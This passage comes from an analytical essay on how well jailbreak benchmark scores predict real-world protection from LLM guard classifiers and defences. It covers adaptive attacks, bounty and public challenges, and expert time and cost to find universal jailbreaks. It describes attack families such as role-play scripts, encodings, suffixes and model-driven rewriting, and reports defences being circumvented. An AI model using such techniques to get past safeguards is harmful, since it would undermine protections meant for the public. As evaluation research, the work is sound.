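The number of attempts is equally uncertain, and without it a developer can't turn a count of successes into a rate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, examine this problem in automated driving, where public records are much better than for jailbreaks. In California, companies testing automated cars have had to report the miles driven and the number of disengagements (occasions when the automated system hands over control or the driver takes it). But each company chose its own routes, vehicles and testing strategy, so a low rate might only mean that its roads were easy. National crash reports don't include mileage, so a company with more cars on the road will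 tend to report more crashes, however safe each car is. One study of Waymo's cars did better by comparing their crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with a benchmark for human drivers. Lin and colleagues note that even this comparison depends on matching the places and conditions, and on the operator's own data.

They describe four ways in which field data can fail to support a comparison, and all four apply to jailbreak reports. The reported event may not be the event of interest, as when a user posts a shocking answer that would help nobody do harm. The number of opportunities may be unknown. The two versions being compared may have served different customers. And a company that invites reports and pays for them will receive more reports than a company that doesn't. Their examples concern cars, not chat models, and they did not test a laboratory score. But their argument matters here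 because people often treat field data as the truth when they check a benchmark, and bad field data can make a good benchmark look useless or a useless one look good.

Attackers may also switch to another model. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the security company Cisco, watched one attacker abandon a model with safety restrictions for an uncensored version, which completed the task. This attacker would count as a success for the defence in the first model's records. That is correct if the question is whether the developer's own system stopped helping, but the total amount of harm may not have changed.

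### Attempts, successes and severity

The expected harm from misuse of a system, per potential attacker, is the product of three terms:

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × average severity of a success

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise AI systems, similarly multiplies the probability of a technical failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm. It keeps misuse out of this calculation, which seems right because attackers, unlike components that break at random, respond to the controls around them.

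A benchmark estimates only the middle term, and only for the attacks the tester chose. The first term also depends on the defence, because people decide whether to attack partly by how likely they think they are to succeed. This can make field data look like the opposite of what happened.

An update can work as the laboratory predicted and still be followed by a higher attack success rate in the field, because the mix of attackers can change. Suppose a system receives 900 attempts a month from casual attackers, who succeed 2% of the time, and 100 from skilled attackers, who succeed 20% of the time. That makes 18 + 20 = 38 successes in 1,000 attempts, a rate of 3.8%. The developer then ships an update that halves both groups' success rates, as predicted. Most of the casual attackers lose interest, and the group's attempts fall to 100 a month, while the skilled attackers still make 100. There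 are now 1 + 10 = 11 successes in 200 attempts, a rate of 5.5%. Successes have fallen by 71%, but a developer that judged the update by the success rate would record it as a failure.

Persistent attackers cause the opposite error. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, someone who keeps trying until an attack works needs 1/p attempts on average. When an update halves p, this person needs twice as many attempts on average. The attacker loses time, and perhaps an account, but still succeeds and does the same harm. Because the success rate per attempt falls by half both in the laboratory and in the field, the benchmark appears to predict protection very well.

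The average severity of successful attacks can also change. In the example, casual attackers accounted for nearly half of the successes before the update and only one of the 11 after it. If skilled attackers do more damage per success, average severity will have risen, and harm will have fallen by less than the number of successes did. For most purposes, the developer should therefore use the number of successes rather than the success rate as its field outcome, and weight it by severity where it can judge severity. However, the rate is easier to estimate from a sample of flagged conversations.

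### Is it enough to rank updates?

Several papers argue that scores like these don't justify claims about a deployed system. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, object to drawing conclusions about deployment from tests of a model's outputs on fixed inputs. Uluırmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of evaluation failures, warn that a safety metric can improve when the property it is meant to measure doesn't. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a claim about a deployed system requires a large enough test, inputs that represent those in deployment, and good results that carry over to inputs the test doesn't contain.

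A developer choosing between two guards can argue that it only needs to know which is better, and that errors common to both cancel out.

This answers part of the criticism, but the rest of the product can still cancel one guard's advantage. Suppose guard B stops 25 benchmark attacks that guard A misses, but the product has an output filter that already catches those 25. B scores higher in the laboratory, but replacing A with B makes the product no safer. Testing the whole product would reveal this, so Vishwarupe and colleagues' objection still applies when the aim is only to rank guards.

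The test can also give a defence information it won't have in use. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined attacks that disguise a request by encoding it. One test procedure gave the defence's internal check the original, undisguised request, while the other gave it only what the attacker had sent, as in real use. For one attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the defence appeared to cut attack success by 63 percentage points under the first procedure and by 3 under the second. The two procedures agreed closely in only one of seven combinations of model and attack (27 points against 24). In four of the seven, the realistic procedure found no significant effect, but the estimates were too uncertain to show whether the defence helped or hurt. Seven combinations are too few to show how common this error is, but a developer comparing this defence with an ordinary input filter under the unrealistic procedure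 could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Large differences between laboratory scores are much safer to act on than small ones. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested a guard model and six other kinds of safeguard against the same attack. The attack succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended system and 3% of the time with the guard model. With five of the other six safeguards, the success rate was within the margin of error for no defence. Field conditions would have to be very unusual for the guard model to be the worst of the seven, but the data do not help rank those five.

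Small differences are harder to measure when attacks rarely succeed. Kaur calculates how much a clean result, with no harmful answers, should shift the odds between a worrying harm rate and one half as high. With 520 prompts, a clean result shifts the odds towards a rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but towards 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are good evidence about common failures and very weak evidence about rare ones, and rejects the view that they are close to worthless. The ranking reply is subject to the same limit. A developer would need about 47,000 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.1% and 0.05% at the usual 5% significance level.

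Calibration matters even when a laboratory test ranks two guards correctly, because some decisions need more than a ranking. Suppose B blocks 200 more harmless requests a day than A. Most developers would probably accept that if B also prevented 50 more harmful answers a day, but they might not if it prevented only one more a month. B is the safer guard in both cases, so to choose between them the developer needs an estimate of how many more harmful answers B will prevent in the field.

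## Do scores on known attacks carry over to new attack families?

New attacks can be very like the ones a developer has already tested, or nothing like them. Suppose a guard classifier's training data contains many prompts that ask a model to play a character who ignores all rules. An attacker can move away from that data in four steps of increasing distance:

- a new prompt in the known family, which uses the same script for a different harmful request;
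- a reworded prompt, which makes the request through the same script in other words;
- a variant, such as one with a different character and story;
- a new family, such as encoding the request.

A benchmark score should carry over best to new prompts and worst to new families. But studies of "novel" attacks cover all four steps, and sometimes the attacks are new only because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. Outsiders also can't be sure that an attack is new to a defence unless they know what its developer trained it on.

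### New prompts and new wording

A crude defence can fail even when the attacks are only new examples of a known type or rewordings of earlier prompts. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a filter with eight keyword patterns on a simulated chat service. In a fixed set of 17 test prompts, the filter blocked all six jailbreaks and both attempts to extract the service's hidden instructions. In a second set of 60 prompts, meant to represent public benchmarks, it blocked only 4 of 20 jailbreaks and 2 of 8 extraction attempts. After Gemini 2.5 Flash reworded each of these prompts five times, the filter blocked 5 of 100 jailbreaks and none of the 40 extraction attempts.

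Rewording therefore cut the two blocking rates by 15 and 25 percentage points, which is the result the paper emphasises. But the filter's blocking rate had already fallen much further, from 100% to 20%, between the first set of prompts and the second, before any rewording. The two experiments counted successes differently, but that is hardly enough to explain such a large fall. The rewording was also especially likely to defeat a keyword filter, because Maiorano told Gemini to avoid the original trigger words. A trained classifier should depend less on particular words, so these figures are a poor guide to how much rewording would reduce its blocking rate.

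### Ten guard classifiers on old and new prompts

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B is probably the best-known benchmark leader to do badly on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared it with nine other public guard classifiers on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from published datasets and 145 were written by Young. More than half of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research work. Most of the new prompts are probably variants of known framings, so the results are better evidence about variants than about new attack families.

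The table gives the percentage of prompts that six of the classifiers handled correctly, by blocking harmful prompts and allowing harmless ones.

| Guard classifier | Published prompts | New prompts | Fall (points) | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 91.8 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 37.9 | 88.0 |
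| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 9.9 | 64.1 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 6.5 | 65.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 97.3 |

Young reports scores on both published and new prompts for nine of the ten classifiers. Qwen3Guard-8B ranked first of the nine on published prompts and fifth on new ones, and the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.10.

Part of the difference in scores comes from the mix of prompts in the two sets. About 500 of the published prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the new ones are. A classifier that allowed everything would score 38% on the published prompts and 7% on the new ones, a fall of 32 points caused entirely by the mix. A classifier that blocked everything would rise from 62% to 93%.

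LlamaGuard-3-8B's fall of 26 points is mostly this effect, because the model allows nearly everything. It blocked about 22% of the published harmful prompts and probably about 19% of the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-1B and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, which had the smallest falls, benefited from the opposite effect, because they wrongly block about a third of harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B still fell sharply when only harmful prompts are counted, from blocking about 90% of the published ones to between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

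Where a developer expects new attacks, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B looks like a better choice than LlamaGuard-3-1B or Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the two models Young suggests may be preferable. Its score fell by 38 points on new prompts, but it is still within the margin of error (about 8 points) of theirs, and it wrongly blocks 12% of harmless prompts rather than a third. A developer needs a high score on new attacks with a tolerable rate of false alarms, and a model whose score starts low and falls only slightly doesn't provide that.

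### Contamination or difficulty?

Young suspects that developers had trained some of the classifiers on benchmark prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts may simply have been harder. Difficulty also varied widely among the published prompts, even though developers could have trained on any of them. Across all the classifiers, the error rate was between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's plain requests and about 55% on two collections of jailbreaks, compared with 97% on the new business-framed prompts. A guard could also reasonably allow some of the new prompts, such as one that asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

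A developer could separate the effects of difficulty and lack of exposure by training two copies of a guard, one with the new kind of attack in its training data and one without. Suppose both copies block 95% of known attacks, but on prompts of the new kind that neither copy has seen, the copy trained on that kind blocks 90% and the other blocks 60%. Then 5 points of the second copy's 35-point drop come from difficulty and 30 from lack of exposure. Outsiders without the training data could run a weaker test by writing new prompts in the benchmark's style. If Qwen3Guard-8B still blocked 90% of those, memorised prompts couldn't explain its benchmark score.

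There doesn't seem to be an easy substitute for testing on new attacks. Young also varied the instruction template for five of the classifiers, and suggests that stability across templates may indicate good generalization. But Qwen3Guard-8B, the most stable of the five, varied by 1.0 point over seven templates, and its score fell more on new attacks than any other classifier's.

### Choosing between defences on a few families

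Even without contamination, comparing defences on a few attack families can mislead a developer who later faces others. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 defences against 19 attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. The defences included Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, and RA-LLM, which removes parts of a prompt and checks what remains.

The Cipher and Jailbroken attacks succeeded on average 1.5% of the time against Prompt Guard and 11.5% against RA-LLM. The other eight attacks in the same part of the results succeeded about 33% of the time against Prompt Guard and 16% against RA-LLM. A developer who tested only Cipher and Jailbroken would have chosen Prompt Guard, which let through the other attacks at about twice the rate RA-LLM did.

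Cipher and Jailbroken were chosen here because they show a reversal, though. Of the 45 possible pairs among those ten attacks, 8 favour Prompt Guard and 37 favour RA-LLM. Among all 19 attacks, 41 of the 171 pairs favour Prompt Guard, and for each of those 41, RA-LLM does better on the other 17 attacks. So a developer who tested these two defences on two random attacks would have picked the wrong defence about a quarter of the time. Cipher and Jailbroken are also weak attacks, which succeeded only 17% and 12% of the time with no defence, leaving little for a defence to prevent. The results don't include over-refusal rates, so RA-LLM may also have blocked more harmless requests.

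Some of the attacks are newer than the defences, so they make a more realistic test. RA-LLM and the perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, both date from 2023. The Past Tense and Overload attacks followed in 2024, and Morpheus in 2025. On average, these three attacks succeeded 65% of the time with no defence, 41% with the perplexity filter and 18% with RA-LLM. The filter therefore prevented about 36% of their successes, compared with 95% for GCG, an older attack that adds improbable text to the prompt. RA-LLM prevented about 72%, nearly the same as its 75% over all 19 attacks.

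Chen and colleagues describe a "generalization crisis" in existing defences. That description seems fair for the perplexity filter, which detects a side effect of one attack technique. But RA-LLM kept 17 of the 19 attacks to a success rate of 0.22 or less, so a defence can work against attacks its designers had never seen. Neither conclusion has much evidence behind it, because the evidence comes from three new attacks on one old model.

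### One set of defences, four kinds of attack

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also used Vicuna-7B, and it measured over-refusal too. The attack described earlier, whose success rate only the guard model cut sharply, was a "fluent" search that combines stock framing sentences. The researchers also tried plain harmful requests, the same requests with a fixed suffix, and a second search in which an attacker model rewrites its prompts based on the replies. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

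| Defence | Plain request | Fixed suffix | Fluent search | Rewriting by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Guard model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

The refusal-priming prompt, an added instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse, cut the success rate of plain and suffix attacks by more than half but had no effect on fluent attacks. The likelihood filter, a kind of perplexity filter, stopped every suffix attack but almost no fluent attacks.

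In each of the first three columns, the guard blocked between 96% and 98% of the prompts, so a developer who saw only those results would choose it. It did the same with a second target model, Llama-2. This is good evidence that its protection carries over between quite different attacks. But when an attacker model rewrote the prompts, the guard let through 19%, compared with 7% for the refusal-priming prompt and 22% for no defence. The paper stresses that about 81% of these attempts failed against the guard, but 78% failed with no defence.

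A more thorough search probably doesn't explain the guard's weakness here, since the rewriting attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request and the fluent attack tried 720. More likely, the guard recognised the stock framing sentences as a jailbreak, while the attacker model found wordings that made the request look innocent. The comparison with no defence may be a little unfair to the guard, because searches against a defence started from the prompts found against the undefended model. Both searches also adapted to the defence they faced, so these results combine the effect of an unfamiliar attack with the effect of that adaptation.

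The refusal-priming prompt wouldn't have been a good choice either, because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The refusal rate rose from 8% to 39% on harmless requests about topics close to the harmful ones, and from 16% to 86% on a second harmless set.

### Judges and unfamiliar attacks

A grader's errors can differ between attack families, which can make a defence appear to carry over better or worse than it does. In the study of layered safeguards, the automated grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. The fluent search produced 197 of these, of which a second grader found 152 harmful. Counting the ungraded answers as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success of the fluent search by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences, but would have changed little for the rewriting attack, which produced only 19 such answers. The results would then have understated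 how much more often the fluent search succeeded.

Chen and colleagues compared 19 judges on answers from an undefended Vicuna-7B. The success rate of the AutoDAN attack was between 0.49 and 0.51 with every judge, but that of the PAIR attack ranged from 0.02 to 0.98 depending on the judge. Changing the judge could therefore move PAIR from the least successful attack in a test to the most successful, even if the answers stayed the same.

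### The same defence on a different model

How well a defence works can depend as much on the underlying model as on the attack. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested a defence that paraphrases each prompt before the model answers it. The attack success rate fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B.

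There were only 20 prompts per model, so the rise on Mistral-7B, from 10 successes to 12, could easily be chance. The fall on Llama-3.1-8B is also doubtful because the rule-based judge missed refusals that contained curly apostrophes. This error affected at least 49 of the model's answers in the main experiment, and using a better judge lowered the model's measured overall attack success rate from 40.8% to 18.4%. Niloy and Rahaman call the defence results provisional.

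The study of layered safeguards has firmer evidence of the same problem. One of its defences makes several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and returns an answer that agrees with the majority of the responses. In tests on the same prompts with and without this defence, it cut the attack success rate on Vicuna-7B from 76% to 54%, but on Llama-2 the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it. The researchers also trained a probe on each model's internal activity. The probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests with Vicuna-7B and 94% with Llama-2. When the requests carried the fixed suffix, it blocked 22% with Vicuna-7B and 93% with Llama-2.

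A developer that replaces the underlying model needs to repeat even the tests on old attacks, unless the defence is a guard that reads only the prompt. That kind of guard makes decisions that don't depend on the model behind it.

### General models as filters

If defences fail on new attack families because they have only learned to recognise old ones, a model with a broad understanding of language should do better. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, tests this idea. The researchers built a benchmark, BELLS, from 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions from three attack families. In January and February 2025 they ran several specialised filters on it. They also asked general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

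The general models scored higher than all the specialised filters. One filter, LLM Guard, did well against two elaborate jailbreak methods but detected none of the requests written in two simple encodings. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard also detected none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories. Some filters flagged every question inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, apparently because they had learned to detect the template rather than harmful content.

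The BELLS score doesn't penalise such mistakes, because it counts false alarms only on plain harmless prompts, but the general models still scored higher. The comparison is less fair in another respect, since developers built some of the filters to detect jailbreaks, not to judge plain requests. The researchers also tested only a handful of filters and had no access to the systems that major AI companies use. These attack techniques may not have been new to the general models, since their training data may have included them.

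Young's results seem to conflict with this, because smaller guards had higher overall accuracy than larger ones of the same make. LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 59.9% and LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 48.4%. But the smaller guard wrongly blocked 36% of harmless prompts, compared with 3% for the larger one, and strictness raises accuracy on a test set where nearly two thirds of the prompts are harmful. The two guards differ too much in strictness for the comparison to show which is better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

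A general model is slower and more expensive than a small filter, which matters when it has to read every request. A model that classifies requests well also isn't necessarily a safe chatbot. On about 30% of the BELLS prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour didn't match its own classification. For example, it answered requests that it had classified as harmful.

### Held-out family tests

None of these studies ran a full held-out family test, in which a developer keeps whole attack families out of a defence's training and tuning data and then tests the defence on them. With ten families, the developer would train the defence on nine, test it on the tenth and repeat until each family has been held out once. The success rates on the held-out families estimate performance against an unfamiliar technique better than the usual benchmark score does.

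To test whether a defence carries over to a new attack family, the developer has to hold out a whole category of attacks from the training data. In the MLCommons taxonomy, for example, holding out one of the seventeen narrow types while leaving its close relatives in the training data only tests carry-over to a variant. The test also needs harmless requests presented in the style of each held-out attack, because without them a guard that blocks anything unusual will appear to generalise perfectly.

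A bad result is more informative than a good one. A guard that fails on a technique known for years will probably fail on some that nobody has thought of yet. The evidence from a good result is limited by the number of families tested, however many prompts each contains. The earlier bound for a test with no successful attacks applies here, with families in place of attempts. If no held-out family defeats the guard, the 95% upper bound on the share of families that would defeat it is 31% for eight families and 15% for nineteen.

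A developer could also know a defence's average attack success rate over known families quite precisely and still have little idea how often attacks from the next family would succeed. In Chen and colleagues' results, RA-LLM's average attack success rate over the 19 attacks is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.03, but the rates for single attacks run from 0.01 to 0.52.

These calculations are too optimistic because they treat new families as random draws from the same pool as the old ones. Attackers design new techniques partly to get round existing defences, so techniques that appear after release are likely to be harder to stop than a random draw. The held-out families may also not be entirely new to the guard. Developers often build a guard on a general language model that may have been trained on text about published jailbreaks, and engineers who know the held-out families may design with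 them in mind. Each time developers use the test results to choose between versions, they also tune the guard slightly to the held-out families.

The guard a developer releases will normally have all ten families in its training data, so it differs from all ten guards in the test. The test measures how well a training method copes with unfamiliar techniques, and the developer has to assume that the released guard will cope equally well. The test can still help the developer choose between two training methods, provided that one beats the other on most of the held-out families and not only on average.

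Splitting by date avoids some of these problems. The developer freezes a guard, waits, and tests it only on attack families that first appear afterwards, so nobody can have trained the guard on those attacks or designed it for them. But this takes months, only a few families may appear in that time, and by then the developer may have replaced the guard.

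## What happens when attackers adapt to the defence?

Unlike a fixed set of attack prompts, real attackers adapt to the defence: they try something, see whether it works, and move on to whatever the defence misses. The developer has usually trained and tuned the defence until it handles the fixed set well, so most of its remaining weaknesses lie outside that set, where attackers will look.

Suppose a test covers ten attack families in equal numbers. Guard A stops nine of them completely and lets through 80% of the tenth, so its attack success rate is 8%. Guard B lets through 15% of every family, so its rate is 15%. A developer who goes by the test will ship A. An attacker who tries the families one by one needs about eight attempts on average to get a first answer past A and about seven to get one past B. After that, the attacker can keep using the family that beats A and succeed 80% of the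 time, while no family succeeds more than 15% of the time against B. Attackers who learn use the most effective family more often, so that family counts for more in the field success rate than it did in the test.

### Thirteen defences for image classifiers

Researchers who work on image classifiers met this problem several years earlier. They study adversarial examples, which are images with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make a classifier mislabel them. Many teams tested their proposed defences only on weak or fixed attacks, and other researchers promptly broke those defences. Researchers then began to expect tests with adaptive attacks. Almost no proposed defence had faced one in 2017, but about a third had by 2018, and nearly all had by 2020.

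In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from three leading machine learning conferences, even though almost all had already been tested against adaptive attacks. Most of the thirteen added no robustness. The researchers chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, before they knew which ones they could break. Their attacks used only known tools and were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

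Many papers claimed that adding a new defence to adversarial training (training a classifier on attack examples) gave more protection than either did alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were weaker than adversarial training by itself, so updates that had looked like improvements in the designers' own tests had made the classifier easier to attack.

Passing an adaptive test doesn't mean much unless the testers tried hard to break the defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this work, because no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences.

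### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did much the same for language models. By then, researchers had mostly gone back to testing defences on old prompts or generic automated attacks. The team, which included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, they chose the type of attack they thought most likely to work, refined it through repeated attempts, and checked the successes by hand. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The paper later appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a major computer security conference.

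| Type of defence | Defence | Success rate of the fitted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% for both |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | every case tested |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% for all three |
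| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | every case tested |

On a standard benchmark for agents, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Those scores did not predict what a determined attacker could do.

Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. The search against the detectors received each detector's confidence score, which a commercial product wouldn't normally reveal. The researchers also assumed plenty of computing power, and they say that they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. But the human participants, who had limited information and feedback, also beat every defence they faced. In a selected subset of scenarios, people succeeded in 100% and the automated search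 in 69%. (The 100% is a collective result. It shows what a crowd can find, and a single attacker would do worse.)

The study helps much less with choosing between defences. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn that the rates aren't necessarily comparable, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve. Even on a shared benchmark, if an attack beats every defence about 95% of the time, the scores will barely differ from one update to the next. If one version of a guard took ten minutes to break and the next took a week, both would get the same score.

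### Anthropic's bounty and public challenge

Anthropic has tested successive versions of one defence against synthetic prompts and against large numbers of people. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guard classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bounty programme. It invited 405 people, of whom an estimated 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports they submitted described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One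 seemed to, but only because a fault in the deployment briefly let text through after the output classifier had flagged it. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, so Anthropic couldn't have released it as it was.

The company then revised its training method and judged the results by automated tests, one of which replayed a sample of the bounty participants' prompts. The prototype had let through 0.5% of them, and a revised version let through fewer while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. However, the participants had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues caution that nobody had targeted the revised version. The prompts were also fairly weak. Only about 16% of them got a harmful answer from a model with no safety training, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions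 to get past the guard.

In another test, the researchers generated jailbreak prompts about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's announcement (2025), there were 10,000 prompts, and classifiers trained for this topic cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The paper reports this result for a held-out set of 5,681 attempts, all using techniques or transformations absent from the classifiers' augmented training data. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was within the margin of error. No single transformation got answers to all ten test questions, which the researchers took as a sign that the classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks.

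Anthropic then opened an eight-question version about chemical weapons to the public for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

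Most attempts failed, as the synthetic score suggested they would, but the inference about universal jailbreaks was proved wrong within a week. The synthetic prompts probably lacked what a person does after the first refusal. They are less likely to have missed a whole new family of attacks, because the most successful strategies on Anthropic's list belong to broad families that were already known, such as role-play and encodings.

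It's tempting to conclude that the prototype was stronger, since it survived more hours of testing than the public version did. The numbers don't really support this. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, a test of 4,720 hours has a 28% chance of finding none:

e^(−4,720 / 3,700) ≈ 0.28

Counting the borderline case as a second success lowers this to 8%. The bounty result is therefore at most weak evidence that the prototype was stronger. The tasks also differed, and the public challenge had an automated grader that gave participants quicker feedback than a real attacker would get.

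### The effort needed to break a defence

If strong attackers eventually break nearly everything, testers can measure how long it takes them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) does this for two leading models released six months apart. Its red team found universal jailbreaks for biological misuse in both, as it has in every system it has tested. This took 10 minutes of expert time for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The jailbreaks worked on 98% and 89% of requests, respectively, so a test that recorded only whether an expert could break each model would have missed the improvement.

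Times like these provide information about real use that an attack success rate can't. Suppose an attacker's chance of finding a jailbreak is constant from minute to minute, and the average search takes 10 minutes against one model and seven hours against another. An attacker who gives up after half an hour will break the first model 95% of the time and the second 7% of the time, but one who keeps going for 40 hours will almost always break either. A developer that knows roughly how long its attackers persist could use expert times to make a rough forecast of how often they will succeed, though ordinary attackers would be slower. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop such an attack.

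The comparison is based on few measurements. If each of the two times comes from a single search, and searches are as random as in the example, two equally strong models would show at least a 40-fold gap in either direction about 5% of the time. The institute also compared two recent models from different providers, for which the searches took 30 minutes and five hours. Equally strong models would show at least a tenfold gap 18% of the time. Expert searches probably vary less than this assumes, which would make the gaps stronger evidence of a real difference. Few people can do this work, so repeating it twenty times for each candidate update isn't realistic.

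The time experts need to break a model also depends on what they already know. The first model took 10 minutes to break because the tester could use a publicly known weakness, while the second took seven hours because it required a new attack. If nobody had published that weakness, the first model might also have taken hours. If someone publishes the attack on the second model, others will be able to break it in the time it takes to copy the attack.

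Test results also depend on the testers' tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, after a model refused a question about a lethal mixture, the same red team used a custom program to send it thousands of automated prompts until it answered. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Better tools can therefore make a stronger defence look weaker than its predecessor, unless the testers also attack the old version with the new tools.

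The effort needed to find a jailbreak varies greatly between topics. For one model, the institute needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other requests. The leader of the red team says in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that this difference is why a model can look robust in its developer's safety report and then embarrass the developer on social media within days.

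Newer tests suggest that experts can still break strong defences within a working day. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify the result, so the six-hour figure may not apply to the system that the public received.

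FAR.AI instead measures an attacker's effort in money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. An attacker could find one that worked in every domain on xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58, and one on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000. Because that figure is a lower bound, it doesn't show which of those two models is harder to break. The estimates also assume a low-skilled attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools to recombine known techniques. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), search with expert guidance found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search on the two weaker models.

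The technical report also compares two successive versions of one model. With expert guidance, FAR.AI found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, and random search found more overall. A tester who looked only at biology would have called Grok 4.5 a clear improvement, but testing a different domain with the same attack method could have reversed the ranking.

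Some searches end without a success, and it would be a mistake to drop them from the average. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents, handles this with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. If S is the number of the first attack strategy that works on a given request, then

Sur(s) = Pr(S > s) and Dis(s) = 1 − Sur(s)

Sur(s) is the probability that none of the first s attack strategies has worked on a request, and Dis(s) is the probability that at least one has. The area under the Dis curve, up to the tester's limit, gives a single score that is higher when attacks succeed sooner. Suppose two guards each fail on 60% of requests within ten strategies, so both have an ordinary attack success rate of 60%. If the first guard's failures all come at the first strategy, its Dis(s) values over the ten strategies add up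 to 6. If the second guard's failures all come at the tenth, the total is 0.6.

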